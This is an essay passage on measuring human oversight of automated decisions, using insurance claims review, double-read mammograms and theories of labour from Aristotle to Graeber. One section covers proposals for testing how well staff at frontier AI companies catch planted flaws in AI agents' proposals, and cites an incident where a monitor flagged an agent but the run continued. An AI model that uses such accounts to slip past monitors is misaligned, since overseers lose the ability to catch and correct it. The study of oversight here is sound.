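The covariance is positive when Anna and Ben tend to miss the same errors. Suppose there are 100 easy errors, of which each reviewer catches 80%, and 100 hard ones, of which each catches 20%. Each reviewer misses half of the 200, so if their misses were unrelated, they would have 50 in common. They actually have 68 in common, and the formula estimates a total of only 147 errors. The covariance is likely to be larger for two reviewers who trained together, or who both read the system's explanation first.

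#### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening programmes show how large this gap can be. In Norway, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. According to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, 487,118 screening examinations detected 3,024 cancers. Both readers had marked 2,327 of them as suspicious, and only one reader had marked the other 697.

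The two-reviewer formula, applied to these figures, implies that at most 52 cancers were missed by both readers. But 735 women whose mammograms both readers had judged negative were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. Some of those tumours probably grew after the examination or were invisible on the image, so 735 is not a count of the readers' mistakes. Still, a hospital that relied on the formula would badly underestimate how many women with a negative result would soon be diagnosed with cancer.

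A second reader finds more cancers. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 mammograms, the first readers detected 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. That is about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 3.8 for the first readers. Most people would probably accept that many false alarms to find a cancer, but an insurer might not accept as many when checking a $200 claim.

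### The system, the person and the two together

Seeded errors and paired reviewers measure what people catch. To find out whether people improve the result, the insurer can compare three arrangements on claims with known answers: the system alone, a person alone, and a person who reviews the system's decisions. It should assign the claims at random, and nobody should see the same claim twice.

Suppose a person working alone decides 930 of 1,000 claims correctly. With the insurer's usual catch and false correction rates, the results would be as follows.

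| System's error rate | System alone | Person alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 960 right | 930 right | 974 right |
| 0.5% | 995 right | 930 right | 988 right |

In both rows, the person does better with the system than without it. If the insurer made only that comparison, it would be satisfied with both results and miss that its reviewers make the system's decisions worse in the second row.

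A real experiment by Goh and colleagues (2024), cited by Margondai and colleagues, has the same pattern as the second row. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment shows why the comparison needs all three groups.

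The difference between 960 and 974 comes from just 34 claims that the reviewer changed, 24 for the better and ten for the worse. If changes were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. At a 0.5% error rate, 1,000 random claims would contain only five errors, too few to measure a catch rate. The insurer could add known errors and adjust the results to the real error rate, though the extra errors might make reviewers more suspicious than usual.

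*READY or Not* (2026) proposes reporting how reliable a particular combination of people and AI is, what it costs and how much review it needs, instead of certifying the AI alone. This suits the insurer because a result for one version of the system and one team of reviewers may not hold if either changes.

### Cases without an agreed answer

All of these methods require somebody to know which decisions were right, which can be difficult even in medicine. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a case counts as positive if a tissue sample confirms cancer, and as negative if doctors find no malignancy or recommend no further tests. A cancer that nobody suspected could therefore count as a correct negative.

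*Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines how public bodies can evaluate AI, measures correctness as agreement with human-assigned labels and acknowledges that some labels may be wrong. It also notes that agreement between versions of one model family is not independent evidence, so the insurer should not use such agreement to settle its reference answers.

For disputes over "reasonable care", three senior reviewers could decide each claim separately. The insurer would calculate catch rates only from claims on which all three agreed, and report how many it had left out. Leaving out the disputed claims probably makes the test easier, so the catch rate would apply only to clear cases. For the disputed claims, the insurer can measure how often two reviewers reach the same decision. That would reveal arbitrary decisions, but it would not show whether both reviewers were too harsh.

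### Performance standards

Margondai and colleagues propose that regulators write oversight duties as measurable standards for people and machines together, not as staffing requirements. The standards would cover detection rates, intervention rates and whether reviewers have kept their skills.

Intervention rates are the weakest of these, because reviewers can meet a target by objecting at random. A detection standard is better, but it has to specify how much evidence is needed. If the law required a catch rate of at least 50%, catching 30 of 50 seeds would not show that the insurer had met it, because the plausible range for the true rate extends down to 46%. Catching 60 of 100 would be just enough. The standard would also need a limit on false corrections.

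Pistillo and colleagues want a US government centre for AI standards to develop reporting rules for companies that build frontier AI. The companies would report the share of deliberately planted flaws that nobody caught, and how often staff rejected deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents on decisions that the company reserves for people. They would also report how long people took to deal with problems. A catch rate alone would count one incident at OpenAI as a success, because a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

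These are proposals. Companies that set their own tests would have an incentive to plant problems that are easy to find, so Pistillo and colleagues want independent examiners to check the reports. They cite US clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples. They also warn that reviewers who suspect a test may behave differently, so the results probably overstate how many real problems people would find.

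### Making claims cheap to challenge

A poor result may mean that the evidence reviewers need is hard to reach, not that the reviewers are at fault. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) argues that code review should make it easy to discover that a change is wrong.

Jarmak's example is a program that retries a failed request. An agent might explain that its new version prevents overload while staying responsive, but this gives the reviewer little to check. If she has the maximum number of attempts, a list of the errors that trigger a retry, and a test that runs through failure and recovery on a simulated clock, she can check whether the retries ever stop and whether two copies of the program could carry out the same action twice.

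The insurer could similarly show the plumber's words about timing next to the word "gradual" in a refusal. Before approving the refusal, the reviewer would answer "Which document shows when the leak began?" instead of "Have you reviewed this claim?" She could not have answered that question from the first page of the kitchen report.

Checks that take little effort can also mislead. Tests written by an agent may repeat its mistaken assumptions, and a check that covers only the edited files will miss a failure elsewhere. Jarmak draws mostly on research that predates agents working on long tasks, so the benefit for reviewing their work is still uncertain.

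Reviewers' opinions are an unreliable way to choose between designs. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, which Jarmak cites, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that making people think before accepting an AI system's answer reduced over-reliance, but participants gave the most effective versions the worst ratings. The insurer could instead randomly assign seeded errors to its old and new screens and compare catch rates, false corrections and time taken. It would need about 150 seeded errors on each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%. With 50 on each, it would probably miss a rise of that size.

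## How this work differs from production, and from labour and action in the classical accounts

The insurer can easily count the decisions its system makes, but it has to plant errors, draw samples or have two people read the same claim to measure its reviewers' work. That work is harder to measure because checking a decision is a different kind of activity from making one. Aristotle, Marx and Arendt distinguished between kinds of activity in ways that help to explain this.

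### What ends the work and what it leaves behind

| | Making an output | Reading and checking it | Contesting it | Repairing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What ends it | The thing exists and does what somebody asked for | A stopping rule, a deadline or tiredness | A ruling, a settlement or giving up | The fault stops recurring, though others may appear |
| What it leaves behind | The thing itself | Better grounds for relying on the thing, often with no visible change | A changed decision, and sometimes a ruling that helps others | A corrected output, compensation, a changed system |
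| How to measure it | Quantity, cost and speed | Catch rate and false correction rate, which need known answers | The share of all wrong decisions that appeals reverse | Time until the fault stops, and the share of affected people who get a correction |
| Who answers for it | The organisation, since software cannot | The reviewer, for what she could have found in the time she had | The organisation, which has to give reasons | Whoever controls the faulty part |

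Karen Feigh, in the essay that the Kansas Press Association republished, describes three burdens on people who check AI output.

The cognitive burden comes partly from not knowing when to stop. People generally know when something they are making is finished, or at least good enough. Someone checking it doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. The contrast is weaker for open-ended production, since a novelist may not know when a chapter is finished either. There is also a logical difference that experience does not remove. A clerk can show that a letter gives a payment date by pointing to the date, but to show that the letter contains no mistakes, she has to look everywhere one could be. A rule such as "two sources for the date of the leak" ends the search, but the insurer has to choose that rule because the claim doesn't provide one.

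Finding an error adds time because the reviewer must have it corrected and then check again. If a check takes 12 minutes, the reviewer finds every error, and one correction in five introduces a new error, checking a wrong claim takes 27 minutes on average. If 4% of claims are wrong, the repeated checks add just over half a minute to the average claim. They add much more to a long report or a large code change, where nearly every draft needs some correction.

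Checking is hard on motivation because a successful check may have nothing to show for it. If 0.5% of the insurer's decisions are wrong, a reviewer who checks 200 a week will encounter no wrong decisions in about 37% of weeks. Her approvals are still useful. At a 4% error rate, and with the usual catch and false correction rates, only about 1.7% of the decisions that reviewers approve are wrong. The customer receives the same letter with or without the check, but the check gives the insurer better reason to rely on that letter, which a token signature does not.

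Checking may also teach people less about their cases than deciding them would. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies that found people remember what they produced far better than what they only read. These experiments mostly use words and short texts, so the effect on claims reviewers is uncertain. The finding could be another reason to have reviewers write down their own decision before they open the system's.

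Feigh compares an AI agent to an extraordinarily fast and polished intern who delivers good and bad work with the same confidence and bears no responsibility for either. The worker still has to answer for a product she did not make. Tate and Yang observe that content that looks professional is cheap and fast to generate, but that real accountability for it is difficult.

### When checking becomes production

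A reviewer who changes one figure in a machine-written letter is repairing it, but one who throws the letter away and writes another from the claim file is producing a letter, whatever her job title. Most editing falls between the two, and whether the machine's draft still limits the result is a better test than the number of words changed. The translators who post-edited the Vonnegut story, for example, were probably still responding to the machine's draft even where they changed a lot.

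Planning with an agent also blurs the contrast between oversight and production. People may already be deciding how to check the agent's output before there is any. Fahn and Li observe that line-by-line review cannot keep up with AI-generated code, and that high-functioning software teams have moved verification "upstream" into specifications, constraints and tests. The scarce skill then becomes defining what counts as correct. For example, a programmer might write a test to check that a charge and an equal refund leave a balance of zero. The test has most of the features of a product, since the programmer can finish it, keep it and count it, but customers never receive it and its purpose is to catch mistakes.

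Planning also includes deciding what to ask for, which is distinct from making an output or checking it. Catalini and colleagues treat this decision as a separate step in what they call a "sandwich", in which people supply the intent, machines carry it out, and people verify the result and take on liability for it.

They also reject the contrast, at least for companies, and call verification "a primary production technology". They argue that when anybody can generate output cheaply, companies will compete on whether customers can trust the outcome. Their own paper is a small example. They thank ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for executing it, say that they provided the intent and the verification themselves, and accept the blame for any remaining errors.

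This is plausible as a claim about what customers pay for, and it is already true in some businesses. An audit firm delivers opinions on other people's accounts, so its checking is production. Whether an activity counts as production depends on what the organisation delivers, and the same person could check the same figures as a producer at the audit firm and as a reviewer at the insurer.

The claim is less helpful as a guide to managing reviewers. The insurer's checks start to do harm because the product has improved, which does not happen with an ordinary production technology.

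### Aristotle on making and doing

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* distinguishes making (*poiesis*) from doing (*praxis*). Making aims at a product separate from the activity, as building aims at a house, while in doing, acting well is itself the aim, as when someone deals fairly with a neighbour. Making requires craft, the knowledge of how to produce something, and doing requires practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for.

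Aristotle distinguishes making from doing by comparing people who err on purpose with people who err by accident. In a craft, the person who errs on purpose is better, but in practical wisdom that person is worse. An engineer who deliberately plants a fault to test a monitoring system shows skill. A reviewer who knowingly approves a wrong refusal is worse than one who missed the error. By this test, rewriting the system's instructions is making, and deciding whether to approve a refusal is doing. Checking needs both kinds of knowledge, since a reviewer uses craft to establish when a pipe burst and practical wisdom to decide what to do if she still has doubts.

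Aristotle's argument for equity fits interpretive work even better. He held that when a general law meets a case its author did not foresee, the law should be corrected to say what its author would have said. The stolen bicycle locked to a wooden fence is such a case. A reviewer who decides whether its owner took "reasonable care" is completing the rule, so a faster rule-follower could not simply replace her.

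Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that the maker is not always the best judge of a product. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and a dinner guest judges the meal better than the cook. This supports giving customers a say in whether a decision is right. The analogy is imperfect because the guest has tasted the whole meal, while an insurance customer sees one letter and none of the insurer's records.

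Aristotle's distinction explains why accuracy alone does not make a good reviewer. It is little help in deciding how many claims she should check, or in understanding what happens when her employer gives her no time to judge them wisely.

### Marx's watchman

In *The Fragment on Machines*, a passage from his notebooks of 1857 and 1858, Marx describes a worker who has much in common with the reviewer.

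1. A hand tool depends on the worker's skill. In an automatic system the machine has the skill, and the worker "supervises it and guards against interruptions".
2. The science built into the machine is not in the worker's mind, so it confronts the worker as a power belonging to somebody else.
3. As industry develops, output depends less on hours of labour and more on science and technology. The human being becomes a "watchman and regulator" who stands beside the process.
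4. Capital continues to measure wealth in labour time while reducing the labour time that production needs.
5. This contradiction undermines production for exchange. Free time, not labour time, then becomes the measure of wealth.

Step 2 describes a reviewer who has to answer for decisions without knowing how they are made. Marx also explains why an organisation might discourage her from stopping the system. He argues that once a business has invested heavily in machinery, every interruption reduces the value of that investment, so the machinery must run continuously. A reviewer who holds up 2,000 claims a day while she makes a phone call causes such an interruption.

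In step 3, Marx argues that hours of human labour matter less and less. Catalini and colleagues predict almost the opposite. In their verification-cost model, the time people have for checking becomes the main limit on what automated systems can safely deliver. The two accounts describe different arrangements, because checking time limits output only where someone has decided that people must inspect every item. If the insurer's reviewers must approve every claim, doubling the number of claims from 10,000 to 20,000 also doubles their work, from 2,000 hours a week to 4,000. If they check only a random 500 to estimate the error rate, they need 100 hours either way, and the estimate is almost equally precise.

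Spence, in *Marx against Marx*, warns against reading these notes as a forecast of the knowledge economy. Marx wrote them privately in February 1858 and never developed the argument. In them he treats value as something labour puts into each product in the factory, but in *Capital* he treats it as a social relation that depends on exchange as well as production. The notes also mention no particular industry, while *Capital*'s chapter on machinery describes employers in named industries using machines to replace skilled men with women and children.

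Spence calls the notes a thought experiment that was bound to fail, partly because nobody can verify or falsify a thought experiment in social theory. That standard is too strict, since it would also rule out many useful economic models. But he is right that the notes contain little. They describe the watchman's position but almost nothing of what he has to know or notice.

#### Productive labour and the wage relation

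In the notes, Marx argues that machinery makes workers dependent only because they encounter it as wage workers and its owner uses it as capital. His definition of productive labour in *Capital* also depends on this relation. A worker is productive if she produces surplus value for a capitalist, meaning value beyond what she receives in wages. His example is a schoolmaster, who is productive when his teaching enriches the owner of the school. By this definition, the same lesson given free to a neighbour's child would not be productive labour.

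This definition does not depend on what a person does, so deciding a claim and checking one are the same kind of labour if the same employer profits from both in the same way. An insurer is an awkward example, because Marx held that clerks who handle buying and selling create no surplus value, even though employing them adds to the firm's profit. But this difficulty would apply equally to clerks who decide claims and those who check them.

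A Marxist could therefore see the reviewer's job as a new form of wage labour, and the contrast with production as a distraction from who owns the system and who sets the pace. This view explains why the reviewer who signs 200 refusals a day needs control over her workload far more than a better theory of judgement, and why the labellers in Kenya took home a fraction of what OpenAI paid for their time.

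The objection explains less about people who contest decisions, because they receive no wage. It also doesn't explain Robodebt, where a government department with no shareholders ignored tribunal rulings for years. Even an employer that cares only about profit has to know what kind of activity it is buying. If it pays for checks by the number completed, as it might pay for bolts, it will get quick signatures and learn nothing from them.

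### Arendt's labour, work and action

Arendt (1958), in *The Human Condition*, accused Marx of treating two different activities as one under the name of labour. She distinguished three.

- Labour serves the needs of the living body. People soon use up what it produces, such as bread, so it has to begin again, and it ends only when the worker dies.
- Work makes durable things, such as tables and houses, which together form a world that outlasts the people who made it. It ends when the worker finishes the object.
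- Action goes on directly between people, without things in between. It depends on "plurality", the fact that everyone is human but nobody is the same as anybody else. People act by speaking to one another and by starting something new.

An extract from Hannah Arendt's lecture *Labor, Work, Action*, published by For Work / Against Work, distinguishes the three activities by purpose. Labour keeps the body alive, work houses it, and action organises how people live together.

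Arendt did not classify office jobs as labour, work or action. Anyone who does is using her terms to make their own argument, and the jobs fit her categories unevenly.

| Task | Nearest term | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Labour | It begins again with every claim and leaves little to see | It does not feed or shelter anyone directly |
| Repairing | Work or labour | A lasting change to a system has an end | Much repair is repeated upkeep |
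| Contesting | Action | A person speaks to others and may start something new | The parties are unequal, and the dispute is often private and about money |
| Reading | Judging, which is outside the three | The reader considers one case from several points of view | She usually has a rule to apply |

#### Where repair belongs

Repair can be labour in Arendt's sense, even though it preserves durable things. She gives labour a second task, protecting the world of made things from decay through "the monotonous performance of daily repeated chores". A reviewer who corrects the same burst-pipe refusal every week is labouring in this sense, while an engineer who changes the system so that the refusals stop is doing something closer to work.

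Even this division depends on how one describes the activity. If new faults arrive every week, the engineer finishes each repair but never finishes his job. The same description could fit a cook, who also finishes each meal.

Arendt discusses the problem of undoing a decision's effects under action. A carpenter can destroy a bad table and start again, but nobody can take back what they have done to another person. She thought forgiveness was the remedy for this, and promises the remedy for not knowing what people will do in future. An insurance policy is such a promise. Replacing the insurer's software does not undo the ten weeks the customer spent without a kitchen, for which only she can forgive the insurer.

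#### Contesting and judging

Contesting a refusal meets some of Arendt's conditions for action. The customer speaks for herself, and her objection may change what happens to other people. But Greek politics, which Arendt took as her model, excluded whatever was merely necessary or useful, and a dispute over $6,000 is both. Arendt also thought people could excel only in public, before their peers. A customer phoning a call centre has no such audience, and neither did Robodebt recipients at their private tribunal hearings.

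The sub-postmasters came much closer to action in Arendt's sense when they stopped disputing shortfalls alone and sued the Post Office together in open court. Her account explains what they gained by appearing together in public, which a count of successful appeals would not show. It is less useful to a customer who just wants her kitchen repaired.

Reading doesn't fit any of the three activities. Arendt deliberately left thought out of *The Human Condition* and turned to judging in later essays and lectures. She borrowed from Kant the ideas of judging a particular case without a general rule that covers it and testing one's opinion by imagining how it looks from other people's positions. She died in 1975, before writing her planned volume on judging.

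A reviewer who asks how the customer, the plumber and the policy's author would each understand "gradual leak" is judging in roughly this sense. When she confirms that a policy expired in March, she is only applying a rule. The comparison therefore fits best for the few claims that the policy's wording does not settle, which are also where a person is hardest to replace.

#### Objections to using Arendt's terms

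Charlton (2025), in *Arendt among the machines*, objects that Arendt never meant labour, work and action as categories for individual jobs or tasks, because most of what people do mixes them. Painting a wall for money might be labour, for example, while painting a mural on it is work, because the mural becomes part of a shared world. He instead uses her terms to ask how technological change affects people's capacity for politics.

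Charlton applies the categories of labour, work and action to Upwork, a platform where clients hire freelancers. He studied Reddit discussions among its freelancers between 2012 and 2020. The freelancers put a lot of effort into getting the platform's algorithm to offer them good jobs, and their shared identity came more from the platform than from their craft. He concludes that such platforms turn work into labour. In his account, the same people engage in action when they discuss and organise on Reddit, and in work when the advice they leave there continues to help others.

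His conclusion goes further than his evidence. The discussions show that freelancers depend on a company that controls their pay and reputation, but someone who designs lasting software through Upwork has still made something durable. Arendt's terms are more useful for describing the software than the contract. But they also give us a reason to ask whether a reviewer's job leaves any room to act. A reviewer has some room if they can discuss a bad rule with colleagues and publicly object to it, but almost none if they work through a queue alone.

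Another objection is that Arendt's ranking undervalues care and maintenance. She places action highest and labour lowest, and draws on Aristotle's list of lives that a free man might choose, which left out slaves, craftsmen and merchants. She writes that the endurance needed for daily upkeep is not courage, and that relentless repetition makes the work painful. Critics who see labour as a source of dignity reject the ranking. A nurse who turns a patient every few hours makes nothing that lasts, but the patient needs her to keep doing it.

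The objection succeeds against Arendt's ranking, but her definitions do not depend on that ranking. Checking is repetitive and leaves little behind, but this does not determine its worth. Arendt grants that the fight against decay is more closely connected to the durable world than other labour is. Her distinctions explain why an organisation that notices only finished products will overlook its reviewers, even though her ranking makes the same mistake.

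Hannah Arendt worried that automation might leave a society of labourers without labour, but for now many of them have work checking its outputs.

### Simondon's interpreter

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon published *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* in 1958, the same year as Arendt's book. He rejected the idea that people should supervise machines as if they were slaves. In his account, machines need a person to coordinate them, as a conductor coordinates an orchestra, and to act as their "living interpreter". He thought the best machines were "open", meaning that people can repair them, adapt them and combine them with others.

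Simondon also explained alienation differently from Marx. For Marx, workers are alienated because somebody else owns the machine and what they make with it. Simondon thought that owners and engineers could be alienated too, if they cared only about the money a machine brought in and did not relate to it as a machine. His ideal was the technician, who understands what happens in a machine between input and output, finds new uses for it and explains it to other people.

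This describes one part of repair well. Suppose the claims system received only the first page of the plumber's report because somebody had once set up a scanner program for one-page invoices. Both programs would be working as designed, and the fault would lie in how they work together. Only a person who understood both would be likely to find it. A reviewer who sees only the refusal cannot do what Simondon asks.

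He was confident that a good technician could understand a machine's inner workings. People can be less confident of that now, because reading a language model's code does not reveal the reasons for its decisions. His interpreter also mediates mainly between machines, and between machines and people who don't understand them, which leaves out disputes between people. For example, an interpreter of the Dutch tax authority's systems could not have protected parents from the all-or-nothing benefit rule.

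In *Capital*, Marx had already compared directing a large workshop to conducting an orchestra, but he added that a capitalist's manager must also get as much as possible out of the workers. Simondon's picture is incomplete without this point, because the person who coordinates the insurer's machines also has an employer with a budget.

### The gap between instructions and the job

Christophe Dejours, a French psychiatrist who studies how work affects the mind, begins with the gap between prescribed work and actual work. Prescribed work is the work set out in the instructions. Actual work is what people have to do to get the result, because no set of instructions covers everything that can happen. When employees "work to rule" and do only what the instructions require, the organisation usually slows down or stops. For Dejours, working consists largely of what people add to the instructions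 to get the result.

An insurer might tell its reviewers to compare each refused claim with the policy and spend 12 minutes on it. One reviewer notices that a plumber's report breaks off mid-sentence, rings him, finds he is busy, and tries again after lunch. The software records one changed decision. Neither that record nor the instructions mention the calls, which sociologists describe as articulation work. This is why managers tend to underestimate how long checking takes, and why a contractor's five-minute check is so much worse than the insurer's own.

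*New Directions for a Critical Theory of Work* explains how the philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty builds on this. He grants that not every job can realistically resemble an artisan's, but argues that any work calls for some practical intelligence specific to its context, so working always develops the worker a little. If he is right, a screen that only lets the reviewer press "approve" takes away something of value, even if her pay stays the same.

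Makers also depart from their instructions, so the gap Dejours describes between prescribed and actual work does not distinguish interpretive work from production. Machines can also fill part of that gap, because a system that learns from past decisions can pick up some of what experienced staff do but have never written down. Dejours therefore explains why nobody can fully specify a reviewer's job in advance, but not why a person will always have to do it.

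He also thinks that people need their colleagues to recognise good work, since colleagues know how hard the job is. Reviewers have trouble getting this recognition because a careful check that found nothing looks the same as a careless one, whereas a colleague can see that a letter is well written. If reviewers spent an hour a week explaining difficult cases to one another, they would be able to see and admire each other's work.

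#### Proofreading as an act of care

Automation can also change what people think they are doing. In *AI, proofing, and the meaning of what we do*, Herzog (2025) describes checking the proofs of one of her academic papers. She had always thought of this as an act of care, a last loving look at a text before publication. The publisher's new system instead gave her a series of queries, some of which she suspected AI had written. She was asked for information that was already there and told to fill in fields she could not edit. Someone or something had added the words "is hard" after a title in her bibliography.

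To explain her frustration, Herzog uses the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that one action can have many true descriptions. A man may be moving his arm, pumping water, poisoning a household and overthrowing a regime at the same time. Psychologists in the 1980s found that people prefer higher-level descriptions of what they are doing, but fall back on lower-level ones when something interrupts them. In one experiment, people who drank coffee from an unwieldy cup weighing about half a kilogram described the action in lower-level terms than people with normal cups. The constant queries had the same effect on Herzog, who came to see her work as just replacing words and correcting fields rather than polishing a paper.

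Herzog's evidence is one experience and a theory for which she found no replications. One reader replied that academic publishers had made such tasks miserable before generative AI existed. Herzog agrees that the technology doesn't require this design. An AI tool could point out three inelegant sentences and leave the author to improve them.

Her argument complicates the advice to ask reviewers specific questions. Asking which document shows when the leak began helps the reviewer decide whether the insurer owes a family money, but forty compulsory boxes about file formats would keep distracting the reviewer from that decision. The insurer should ask reviewers only the questions that bring them closer to the decision and let a program answer the rest.

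### Who has to understand whom

The anthropologist David Graeber's term "interpretive labour" is narrower than interpretive work. It means the effort of imagining how things look to somebody else. In *The Utopia of Rules* (2015), he argued that unequal power makes the weaker party do most of it. Servants, for example, know a great deal about their employers' moods, while their employers may know almost nothing about theirs. People with power can back their orders with force or dismissal, so they don't need to understand the people they command.

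One of his examples is a restaurant kitchen where something has gone badly wrong. The boss is likely to pick someone to blame and threaten to fire them. The staff who cannot hire or fire anybody have to work out what happened, so that it doesn't happen again.

Graeber's argument explains why a disputed claim takes more effort from the customer than from the insurer. The customer has to guess what "gradual" means to the insurer, what evidence would count and which department could change the decision. The insurer does not have to know that she has been washing dishes in the bath for ten weeks. Robodebt recipients also had to work out the government's averaging formula, while the department did not have to listen to them.

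Powerful organisations do study the people below them. Insurers collect large amounts of data on their customers, and shops have better records of what people buy than the buyers do. Graeber's claim holds best for the effort to see a decision from the other person's point of view. It doesn't cover the technical part of interpretive work, such as finding out why a payment program didn't account for a refund, because that doesn't require imagining what anyone thinks or feels.

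AI could reduce the customer's share of this labour by explaining the policy and drafting her appeal. It could as easily increase her share, if the insurer put a chatbot in place of the person who used to listen to her. She would then have to learn how to phrase her problem so that the chatbot recognised it.

In *Making AI work*, Waelen and Deranty (2026) map the human labour along the whole chain that produces AI systems, including the people who label data and moderate content. Both the customer and the reviewer are unlikely to meet these workers. Waelen and Deranty borrow an image from the philosopher Max Horkheimer, who in 1930 described society as a skyscraper with a slaughterhouse in the basement, a cathedral for a roof and a beautiful view of the stars from the upper floors.

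Waelen and Deranty base their argument on Axel Honneth's theory of recognition, which holds that people need others to care for them, respect their rights and value what they contribute. They argue that the AI industry denies many workers this recognition when it pays them badly, hides their part in the product, and treats people in poorer countries as cheap and replaceable. Their central idea is recognition rather than exploitation because some of these injuries are social, cultural or geopolitical as well as economic. They accept that other critical theories could also work.

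Recognition can become a cheap substitute for money, and a labeller might reasonably prefer a higher wage to a mention in the credits. Honneth's theory can accommodate this, because pay is one way a society shows what it values. But the theory does not determine how much a labeller should earn or whether a particular label was right.

The map corrects the ordinary picture of a person checking a machine by including the people whose judgements the machine learned from. Suppose a labeller with 20 seconds for each example marked a photograph of a burst pipe as "corrosion", and an insurer's claims system learned from thousands of labels like it. When the insurer's reviewer rejects the system's decision years later, she is also disagreeing with the labeller's hurried reading, though the labeller will probably never hear about it.
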